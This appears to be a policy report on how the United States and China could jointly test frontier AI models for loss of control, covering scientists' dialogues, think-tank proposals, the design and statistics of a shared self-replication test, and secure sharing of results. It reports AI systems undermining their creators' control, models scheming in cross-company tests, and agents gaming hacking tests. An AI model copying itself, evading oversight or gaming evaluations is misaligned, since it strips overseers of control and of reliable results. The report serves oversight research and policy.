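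The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the best technical partner for CAISI. It has tested Chinese and foreign models for signs of loss of control, and it has used UK AISI's Inspect software, which CAISI also uses. It also develops models, so its judgements about Chinese competitors would need outside checks. Tsinghua is better suited to hosting discussions, since its experts have spent years talking to Americans about AI and national security. However, a university cannot promise access to a company's models.

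CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory would need little more than their governments' permission to compare methods or test an open-weight model, and CnAISDA could issue the invitation. Recognising each other's results on unreleased models would require much more from the Chinese side, because a regulator or ministry would have to get access to each model, confirm that it was the version the company actually used, and take responsibility if the report was wrong.

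## Who has proposed joint evaluation, and who objects?

Since 2024, scientists from both countries have called for common limits on AI systems and ways to check each other's safety claims. American think tanks mostly make a smaller proposal, that the two governments exchange testing methods. Explicit references to joint evaluation come mainly from Chinese publications, such as the World Internet Conference report and *Qiushi*'s November article, neither of which commits Beijing to anything. Critics argue that talks would restrain only the United States, that China would use them to gain prestige or information, or that a joint test is unnecessary.

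### The scientists' dialogues

The most prominent unofficial talks on loss of control are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023, and four more have followed. They are Track II dialogues, meaning that the experts who take part do not speak for their governments.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the Fudan researchers later quoted. Its red line on replication covers new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, so it applies to autonomous AI research. Another red line rules out any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines, because no test of such a system would be reliable.

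To enforce the red lines, the scientists wanted access to global markets to depend on an international audit of each country's AI regulations. The proposal does not fit any of the five degrees of sharing, because they all concern tests of models.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement. Two years later, his company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". This would not necessarily cross the statement's red line, since people at Zhipu could approve and supervise the training, but that depends on what counts as human approval.

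The Venice meeting that September went further towards mutual recognition. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would require developers of the most capable models to give their own government a safety case, a detailed argument that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check the developers' claims before release, and countries would then work towards recognising each other's frameworks. The scientists also wanted research into methods that would let one state check another's safety claims. They thought testing was not enough because it gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

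Participants at the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 concluded that some AI systems already had the ability and propensity to undermine their creators' control. They called for verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Countries would probably need to accept each other's test results for such a body to work, though the summary does not describe a test.

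The Shanghai signatories included several people whose institutions could carry out a joint evaluation: Xudong Pan of the Fudan replication experiments, two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Their signatures don't commit their employers, but they show that qualified people in both countries accept the basic idea.

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, produced a declaration that focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse and mentioned loss of control among the challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The scientists expected people with little technical skill to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They met three months before the Hugging Face break-in, so they might rank the dangers differently now.

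*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* involves some of the same people but sets an agenda for researchers in general. It has separate sections on assessing loss of control and on secure infrastructure for evaluations. Of the five degrees, it fits the exchange of methods.

### What policy researchers propose

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Saad Siddiqui and co-authors, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies to find subjects on which the two countries already agreed. Agreement was strong on reliability and transparency, but only moderate on evaluations. Both countries wanted tests before and after release, but American documents focused on whether models could help with weapons or hacking, while Chinese ones focused on the content models produced. A benchmark from CAICT, for example,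 put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography.

They also found some concern about self-replication and evading human control in the Chinese documents, but far more in the American ones. That finding is out of date, because they collected the documents in April 2024, before TC260 published its first framework, and much of the American material came from the Biden order that Trump later revoked. Repeating the comparison today with only national government documents would probably turn up more about loss of control on the Chinese side.

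Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. They favour writing common protocols, which is mostly coordination. One of their suggestions is an agreed definition of an AI incident, which Washington and Beijing still lack for the channel they announced in September.

The proposals of 2026 respond to the official talks. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own models safer for its own reasons and share information that helped both. He considers methods of testing for dangerous abilities among the most valuable information to share, and specifically names the ability to evade a human operator's control. If the technical details proved too sensitive, officials could discuss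 their general approach to testing instead.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt the same framework in their Brookings article, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want government specialists to meet regularly to exchange testing protocols and ways of reducing risk. Their initial list of risks covers cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. It omits loss of control, although the specialists would discuss ways to keep models inside safe environments.

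The most ambitious of the think-tank proposals is Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published ten days before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York. It recommends that the Americans begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions from the Chinese. It then lists five results the talks could produce:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings
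- a definition of a genuine security threat from frontier AI
- a working group on how each side uses tests and restrictions to control the pace of development
- a declaration that both countries should publish research on controlling AI
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi about loss of control

The working group would also explore what China meant by "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously dangerous capabilities. The Center for American Progress calls this a Chinese proposal. The proposal may come from a post by the state broadcaster CCTV. Many observers read the post as Beijing's conditions for the talks, but it does not carry the authority of a government offer. The think tank also wants Washington to consult its allies before seriously considering any joint mechanism.

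In September the US and Chinese governments agreed on something like a crisis hotline. They did not publish a definition of a security threat or a joint statement on loss of control.

Other American writers concentrated on keeping the two governments in contact. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology wanted the governments to talk regularly before a crisis. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published during the September summit week, predicted little immediate progress but urged the leaders to start building channels they would need later. A channel alone would not reach the first degree of sharing.

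In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong of Tsinghua University's CISS proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere decide which capabilities to test, what evidence to require before a system's release, and how to run independent checks without exposing a model's weights.

| Proposal | What the two sides would share | Degree of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS in Venice | Safety frameworks and ways to check claims | Recognising each other's results, eventually |
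| *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* | Views on subjects where their policies overlap | Exchanging methods, at most |
| Bucknall and colleagues | Common protocols and research on verification | Exchanging methods, perhaps leading to the same tests run separately |
| Sheehan | Approaches to testing and news of emerging threats | Exchanging methods |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Testing protocols and ways to reduce risk | Exchanging methods |
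| Center for American Progress | Testing practices and research on control | Exchanging methods, with joint testing to be explored |
| Dong | Agreed tests, standards of evidence and independent checks | Could support recognising each other's results |

These proposals come from a small community whose members read each other's work and collaborate, which partly explains their broad agreement on exchanging methods first. Siddiqui, for example, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and helped write both 2025 papers.

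### Where the proposals disagree

The largest disagreement is over whether to begin with loss of control or misuse. Tsinghua CISS sees misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Neither government wants these groups to have a biological weapon, and the subject can stay fairly technical.

Participants in a small poll by Kimmel also favoured topics related to misuse. He asked seven former American officials with experience of US–China talks, and six people involved in Track II work or AI safety, to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. Weapons risks, biosecurity controls, non-state actors and nuclear risk had the highest combined scores. Kimmel recruited most of the participants through his own contacts, so the poll is better evidence of what some experienced people think than of expert opinion in general.

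The Center for American Progress puts loss of control first because of the summer's incidents. This choice is also practical, since a failure at an American company gives the two countries a real case to examine without either accusing the other of an attack. But tests for loss of control also measure hacking ability, so the subject is less separate from military competition than it looks.

There is also disagreement about whether to begin with methods or with results that the other side can check. Sheehan thinks that if Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, American specialists can often tell by talking to them whether they have thought seriously about it. Dong wants mechanisms that make deception harder and less worthwhile. Both are probably right about different stages, because an experienced tester may recognise a serious testing programme from a conversation but could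 not judge from it whether a particular model had passed.

MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting on mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They want each country to send both senior officials and technical specialists.

Much of the expertise is outside government. Kimmel suggests that Washington ask companies and researchers for public comments before the talks, as it did for the Board of Trade. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes the Singapore researcher Manoj Harjani, who sees the private sector's absence as a weakness of the current plans. Companies hold the unreleased models, so if officials agree on a test without involving the companies, they might have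 no models to run it on.

### Would China gain more than the United States?

Critics fear that an agreement would restrain the United States but not China. American companies face scrutiny from courts, journalists and Congress, so somebody would probably notice if one of them broke a promise to delay a model. A Chinese company could break the same promise, and Washington might never find out. Kimmel cites a 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. It was unenforceable and did not last. Bessent made a similar argument on 8 September when he ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause".

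This objection is strong against a joint slowdown but much weaker against an exchange of methods, which would not require either country to delay anything. Lonergan (2026) argues similarly in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September agreements would not restrain innovation on either side or change the balance of AI power. Sheehan would also keep bargaining out of the talks, because he thinks safety work done as a half-hearted concession to another country would fail. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that neither side's safety measures should depend on the other's.

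The Center for American Progress has to answer more objections because it links testing to slowing development. It argues that the two sides need only self-interest to cooperate, not trust. An uncontrolled AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the Party probably worries more about a rushed American model than about Chinese ones. This gives Beijing a reason to talk but does not prove it would keep a promise to slow down.

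China might also want the talks more than any results. Kimmel reports the view that long negotiations suit Beijing because they delay changes to the status quo. Talks can also make a government look responsible and give leaders something to announce after a difficult summit. Chinese participants could learn how Americans test models and how far ahead the best American models are. MacCarthy and Schonander note that a Chinese think tank had already asked Anthropic for access to Mythos and that Dario Amodei refused.

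Kimmel thinks many of the critics' points are fair but do not rule out cooperation on dangers that affect both countries. He would leave export controls to the existing economic talks and accept that the two governments will never agree on censorship. Sheehan would abandon the talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for access to chips. An exchange about tests also has a practical advantage over a communiqué. Each side has to produce work that the other's specialists can criticise, so a delegation interested only in appearances would struggle to keep up the pretence.

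It could still collect information. In response, Sheehan proposes comparing how much each technique affects safety and capability before sharing it. He would want even an adversary to adopt one that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. But nobody can measure safety that precisely, and the two governments would also need technical ways to protect their secrets.

Beijing has similar suspicions. Kimmel thinks it may see ambitious proposals as a covert attempt to contain China, and points out that it appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while its arsenal is smaller. If it takes the same approach to AI, it may resist opening its models to inspection until it has caught up.

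### Is a joint test needed at all?

Some people doubt that loss of control is real enough to justify joint evaluation. No model is publicly known to have stolen its own weights and kept itself running against its owner's wishes. The worst incidents of 2026 happened during hacking tests, often with safeguards switched off, and the agents were mostly trying to pass the tests. Criminals are already using AI to do harm, and officials have limited time. Even the scientists who signed the London declaration put hacking and biological misuse first.

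These are good reasons to keep working on misuse, but uncertainty about a danger is also a reason to test for it. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* observed after the 2023 Biden–Xi meeting that people disagreed, both between and within the two countries, about what the problem was. An experiment that both sides could repeat might settle some of that disagreement, even if the result was reassuring. It would also cost little compared with training a frontier model.

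Others think an alert system would be enough. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides would need to recognise shared vulnerabilities to notify each other of incidents, but would not need to build trust first. He wants named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. These could start sooner than a joint test and would probably be more useful in the first hours of a crisis.

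However, the other side may not answer an emergency line. According to Kimmel, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on one during the Chinese spy balloon incident in 2023, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Specialists who had already worked together on tests might be more willing to answer. They would also have a common basis for Sun's classification of incidents. But politics could interrupt their work too, just as China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

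The last major objection is that each country should first test its own models properly. Sheehan, who favours talks, expects the most important decisions to be made domestically. CAISI is short of money and has no permanent director, and neither country's law generally requires frontier models to be tested for loss of control before release. Officials who spent a year designing a joint test could neglect the systems they already have the power to examine.

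The CCTV post used a version of this argument against Washington, demanding that the United States investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict models. The Center for American Progress replies that this has mostly happened already, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires audits. That reply is generous, since the audits do not begin until 2028 and the federal testing framework was still secret when the think tank published its report.

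Domestic testing has to come before mutual recognition, because neither side can accept results that the other has not produced. The two sides can exchange methods before then. An institute that has just started testing for loss of control may learn more from a foreign colleague's mistakes than one with a finished programme would. For the same reason, Casper's proposal in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* may be a good starting point. It concerns the oversight of open-weight models, which institutes in both countries can already test.

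### Have unofficial talks changed policy?

According to Kimmel, Concordia AI counts 12 Track II (unofficial) dialogues on AI between China and the West. There is some circumstantial evidence that such talks have influenced Chinese policy, but little that they have influenced American policy.

The best evidence of IDAIS's influence in China is the wording of Chinese documents. IDAIS proposed a red line on autonomous replication in March 2024 and early-warning thresholds in its Venice statement that September. TC260's first framework, published the same month, listed AI copying itself as a risk. When CnAISDA launched in February 2025, it called for both red lines and early-warning thresholds. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed the Venice statement and were prominent in CnAISDA, so they could have brought the ideas to it.

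The scientists also had access to officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but does not say what the officials did afterwards. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation whose chief executive had signed the statement, published the article on its website. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in July 2025.

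But the ideas could have reached Beijing in other ways, since Chinese leaders evidently had their own advisers who took the risk seriously. Concordia AI also reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, publicly warned that self-improving AI could escape control.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may have helped prepare the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes five years of quiet meetings in neutral countries about how each side decides on the use of AI in national security. The subject of the meetings matches that of the statement, but this does not show that the meetings led to it.

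In the United States, Biden's order mentioned self-replication in October 2023, the same month as the first IDAIS meeting, so the dialogues are very unlikely to have prompted its inclusion. Trump's policies have since moved away from the subject. Kimmel's former officials were also less optimistic than his Track II group about almost every topic, and he concludes that AI safety experts need to make a more convincing case to people who have spent years negotiating with China.

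## How would a common test be run?

An American and a Chinese institute could agree on one harm, write and translate tasks for it, set a common budget and tools, and check that they get similar scores on an open-weight model. Each would then run the test in its own country, compare results with the other, and follow an agreed plan if a score was too high. Other organisations have already tried most of these steps.

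The best precedents among governments come from the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint exercises. The second, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages. The third, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested agents. Singapore led its work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led its work on hacking. Neither the United States nor China is listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. Both exercises aimed mainly to improve testing methods, so the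 reports are unusually frank about what went wrong.

Companies have a precedent too. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models.

### Choosing the harm and the tasks

The institutes would divide autonomous replication into stages, as existing tests do, and agree on an observable result for each. For the last stage, success could mean that the copy still answers messages an hour after testers delete the original.

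The institutes also need a rule for partial success. In the third network exercise, some agents started a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. Human reviewers failed these agents for doing part of the task. Some AI judges (models that grade other models' work) passed them because the task was unfinished. The same problem would arise in a replication test if an agent rented a server and then asked permission to continue. Seah and colleagues recommend settling borderline cases like this before testing starts.

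The tasks can be public or new. Public tasks are easy to obtain and both sides can inspect them, but developers may have trained their models on them. The network mostly used public tasks, and had to rewrite some because they were designed for chatbots. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks.

If only one country writes the tasks, they may accidentally favor or disadvantage its own models. OpenAI (2025) had this problem when it tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would keep to their original instructions under pressure from a user. Its staff had found the most effective forms of pressure by attacking OpenAI's models, and then replayed the same messages to Claude. Claude did slightly better than OpenAI's o3, but the messages targeted the weaknesses of OpenAI's models. An American and a Chinese institute could reduce this bias by each writing half of the tasks.

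Mistakes in tasks are common. In the third exercise, the instructions for one hacking task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a download that the test machine could not make, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Before the test, somebody at each institute should complete every task on the machine the agents will use.

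### Translating the test

Translating an agent's task also means translating parts of its tools, the small programs it can call. The network's institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools for the third exercise. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, and the agent failed because it could not find the name.

A single word can change how a model responds. Vij and colleagues describe an English prompt that asked a model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds more innocent. A replication test would have the same problem if the English text told an agent to replicate itself and the Chinese text told it to make a backup.

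Australia handled the Mandarin part of the third exercise. The larger model refused 56% of openly malicious fraud requests in English and 38% in Mandarin. The smaller model did better in Mandarin on ordinary tasks that risked leaking information, passing 48% compared with 12% in English. Most of its English failures came from trouble using the tools, so the low score is weak evidence of whether it would protect information.

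A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. Both models seemed better at resisting some malicious instructions in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers suspected that the models were simply worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

The institutes could avoid these problems by running every test in English, but they would miss any danger that appears only in Chinese. If they use both languages, each institute should run both versions. If each tested only in its own language, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the language or the institute.

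### Tools, attempts and spending

The hacking part of the third exercise is the best model for this step. Testers from Britain, the European Union and Australia gave two openly released models 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The testers all began with the same command-line tools and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and then changed one setting at a time.

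Most changes made little difference. The choice of task set mattered most, which is a reason not to rely on one replication task. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. On the harder task set, one model used up its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself. Seah and colleagues caution that more capable models may benefit from a higher limit. Agents in late 2026 can work productively for far longer, so a limit chosen for the tested models would probably understate what newer agents can do.

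Identical settings make two institutes' results easy to compare, but they can favour one model over another because models respond differently to the same setting. Seah and colleagues suggest running quick trials to find the best settings for each model. The institutes could report two scores, one under identical settings and one from their best effort within a common spending limit. The first would show whether the institutes agree, and the second would be a better guide to how dangerous the model is.

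The exercise also found that running more than five attempts per task did little to reduce uncertainty in average scores across dozens of tasks. Two institutes using a single replication task would need many more attempts.

### Calibrating, then testing separately

Both institutes would calibrate by downloading the same open-weight model, comparing digital fingerprints to confirm that the files match, and running the test with identical settings. If their scores differed, they would look for the cause before testing anything more sensitive. In the second network exercise, Australia and Japan repeated some of Singapore's tests on slightly different computing set-ups to see whether the differences affected the results.

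Small differences in settings are easy to overlook. In the third exercise, one model sampled from only the 64 most likely tokens at each step while the other had no such limit, which may be why temperature affected them differently. A model that succeeds at copying itself about half the time would be more useful for the test than one too weak to do it at all. The weaker model would score zero at both institutes, and they would learn nothing about whether their methods agree.

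The network often let one institute run the models for everyone. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests, and others translated the tasks and reviewed the results. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya has no documented role in running any. This arrangement saves money among partners who trust each other, but Washington and Beijing would each want to run the test on their own machines.

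Running the test carries risks. *AI Safety* (2026) points out that in the Anthropic tests accidentally left online, the instructions also did not limit where agents could search. The same mistakes in a US–China test could send an American-run agent into a Chinese company's servers. Both institutes should check the network connections before every run and tell the agent what is off limits.

Scores can be wrong even when the test runs properly. In the third exercise, one AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans. A replication test can avoid part of this problem because a computer can check whether a copy is running. People would still have to check the transcripts for cheating. Singapore kept the AI judges' verdicts on a separate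 sheet so that the verdicts would not influence the human reviewers, and a US–China test could do the same.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. All six models were already public. Each company used its own tests with few changes, and both relaxed some safeguards around their models so the tests could run.

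Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic judged o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models, while the other three were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming. Opus 4 schemed more when it could reason before answering, so the result would be hard to repeat if testers didn't record that setting.

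OpenAI warned against treating the scores as exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better. Its automatic grader also made mistakes, and after allowing for them, OpenAI found that Claude performed about as well as o3 on one jailbreak-resistance test. OpenAI concluded that more standardized scaffolding would make future rounds easier. The exercise shows that rivals can test each other's released models and publish unflattering findings. It is weaker evidence about mutual recognition, because the companies did not run a common test and neither had to accept the other's verdict.

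OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again in 2026, this time under a contract, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models through the usual programming interface, but not to unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

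*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies dropped the deal for reasons that are not public. Ehsan suggests two obstacles, distillation and the enormous legal liability a company could face if it released a model after a rival's written warning. Both are plausible, but they are an outsider's guesses. The companies did not stop cooperating altogether, since OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

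Governments would have versions of both worries. A ministry that ignored a foreign warning about a domestic model would look negligent if the model later escaped. This gives officials a reason to act on warnings but also to avoid asking for them.

### Nine successes against five

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute give the same open-weight model the same replication task. The model succeeds in nine of ten attempts at the American institute and five of ten at the Chinese one. American officials might suspect that the Chinese institute did not try hard, and Chinese officials might suspect the American institute of exaggerating.

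The gap may be due to chance. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a success rate, puts the model's true rate between about 60% and 98% at the American institute and between 24% and 76% at the Chinese one, so the two intervals overlap. By Fisher's exact test, if the model were equally likely to succeed at both places, a gap at least this large would appear about 14% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck by the usual 5% standard.

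The result does not show that the institutes agree, either. If the true rates were 90% and 50%, ten attempts each would produce a statistically significant gap only about 30% of the time, so the institutes need more attempts.

| Attempts at each institute | American result | Chinese result | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 successes (60–98%) | 5 successes (24–76%) | About 14% |
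| 100 | 90 successes (83–94%) | 50 successes (40–60%) | Less than one in a million |

If the same rates held over 100 attempts each, chance would no longer plausibly explain the gap. The true gap would probably be between 28 and 51 percentage points. But the extra attempts would not show what caused it, and they would cover only this one task.

Elicitation could cause the two institutes' results to differ even if both followed the written rules and reported honestly. For example, the model's copy might fail to start because some software is missing. The American scaffold might show the model the whole error message, so the model installs the software and carries on, while the Chinese scaffold cuts long messages short to save money, so the model never sees the line that names the missing software.

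They could find the cause by swapping scaffolds. Each would run the other's scaffold on its own machines, again with 100 attempts. The results might look like this:

| | American machines | Chinese machines |
|---|---|---|
| American scaffold | 90% | 88% |
| Chinese scaffold | 52% | 50% |

Here the score depends on the scaffold and hardly at all on the machines. If it had depended on the machines, the institutes would look for differences in software, network settings or model files. Since the scaffold is responsible, they should use the higher score as their measure of capability, provided the transcripts show no cheating. The model can evidently do the task about 90% of the time with reasonable help, which someone outside the test could also give it.

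### What score should trigger a response?

These two network exercises and the companies' cross-test attached no consequences to scores, so the two countries would have little experience to draw on. They should set the score limits that trigger consequences before seeing any results, because afterwards each would know which limits would let its own companies avoid them.

A limit also needs a rule for uncertainty. Suppose both countries agree to act if a model can complete the replication task more than half the time. After ten attempts each, the whole American uncertainty interval is above 50%, but the Chinese interval extends from well below 50% to well above it. A sensible rule would be to act when the whole interval is above the limit and to run more attempts when the limit falls inside it. The rule would also need a minimum number of attempts, or an institute could protect a domestic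 company by testing so little that the interval stayed wide.

A 50% success rate may be far too high a limit for a model that will run as thousands of agents, but checking a lower limit takes many attempts. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, testers would need roughly 300 attempts without a success.

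The response could begin with a retest and a private notice to the other government. A higher score could require stronger security around the model or a delay in its release. If the weights were already public, the developer could still hold back the next model. In each country, someone with authority over the developer would have to agree to the response in advance.

### What mutual recognition requires

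Matching scores on an open-weight model would show that two institutes can run the same test, but not that either will report honestly on a model the other cannot see. To verify honest reporting, each country needs ways to check the other's work.

A US–China auditor could review an institute's testing methods without repeating every run. METR has already reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight gpt-oss models and an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The auditor should also ask whether the institute is free to report bad news. Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator needs to use its own judgement and publish without undue influence, to be able to run and repeat its tests, and to have stable enough support to continue. The changes to CAISI's name and leadership in 2026 would make a Chinese auditor doubt that the institute has such stable support.

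Developers may resist letting outside evaluators publish freely. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they fear for their trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). A developer could reasonably ask to remove a trade secret from a report. But if it could also block publication of the score, the other country would have no reason to trust a published pass, because it would never hear about the failures.

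Each institute should record the model version and settings and keep the complete transcripts and a list of all runs, including those it discarded, so that outsiders can check a result after the test. For example, in the main analysis of the network's own report, Seah and colleagues say that higher temperature hurt the model they call E and left Model F unaffected, but in their closing summary they say the reverse. Someone with the original logs could correct this quickly, but a government with only the summary might configure its next test wrongly. A separate problem is how much of these records each side could show the other without revealing secrets.

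Retesting would catch mistakes that don't show up in the records. Each country could choose a few of the other's tests at random and ask for them to be repeated, preferably with an observer present. If the model is open-weight, it could repeat the test itself. A recognised result should expire when the developer changes the model or gives it new tools. Even without such changes, it should expire after a few months, because better elicitation may bring out abilities that the original testers missed.

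The two sides will still disagree sometimes, as Frontier Security and UK AISI did over Kimi K3, so they need to agree in advance on how to resolve disputes. The institutes could first exchange the relevant logs and swap scaffolds. If that failed, a third institute could run the test. Singapore is a natural candidate because it has led much of the network's work and has already collaborated with a Chinese institute. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that Singapore ran with South Korea on whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks. Until the third institute reported, both governments could treat the higher danger score as correct, so that neither would gain by prolonging the dispute.

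## How could results be shared without giving secrets away?

The United States and China could exchange test methods, and results for models that anyone can download, without revealing much. Sharing results for unreleased models is harder. Each government could report only whether a model had crossed an agreed limit, and cryptography or special hardware might let the other side check part of that claim. But no existing technique would let either country test the other's most advanced secret models thoroughly without learning anything else of value.

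### What a test result gives away

Any report on an unreleased model reveals that it exists, and a score also reveals how capable it is. The country that is behind, which at present is usually China, gains most because it learns how far it has to go and which abilities are within reach.

A full account of the test also gives away elicitation techniques, which would help the side with the weaker testers most.

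Developers can use the test tasks to get misleadingly good scores, and leaks are common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Some tasks also contain national secrets. Bucknall and colleagues point out that estimating the danger AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which would interest a foreign military.

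Weaknesses in a model's safeguards are useful to criminals and to both countries' spies. A tester with direct access to a model could also copy its behaviour, tamper with it or try to steal its weights.

Chinese testers would risk revealing their test questions much more than American testers would, because the leading American models are closed and many Chinese ones are open-weight. An American institute can download a DeepSeek model and test it on its own machines without DeepSeek seeing the questions. A Chinese institute that tests a closed American model through its public service has to send its questions to the company in readable form.

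But an equal exchange of scores would favour Beijing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as intending to remain open-weight, so CAISI can keep measuring its models. Beijing cannot measure unreleased American models this way. Washington would gain more if the exchange included Chinese models before their release, such as the version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai tested before publishing the weights.

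### Export controls and classified tests

American law might treat a joint test as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that someone who releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States may legally have exported it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Giving a Chinese tester a model's weights would probably count. It is less clear whether letting the tester send the model questions and read its answers would count.

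On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. An official said that another company had claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

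The order's legal basis was doubtful. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress is considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department may lack that power now. An Anthropic customer has sued. But the department justified the order partly by the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China would use the models, so a Chinese state institute would find it especially hard to get a licence. And since Lutnick's letter came without warning, a company planning a joint test would have to allow for another.

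Export controls might cover test records too. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised the possibility that a single answer from a model counts as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. On that reading, CAISI might need a licence to show Chinese colleagues a transcript in which a model writes working attack code, even if they never used the model.

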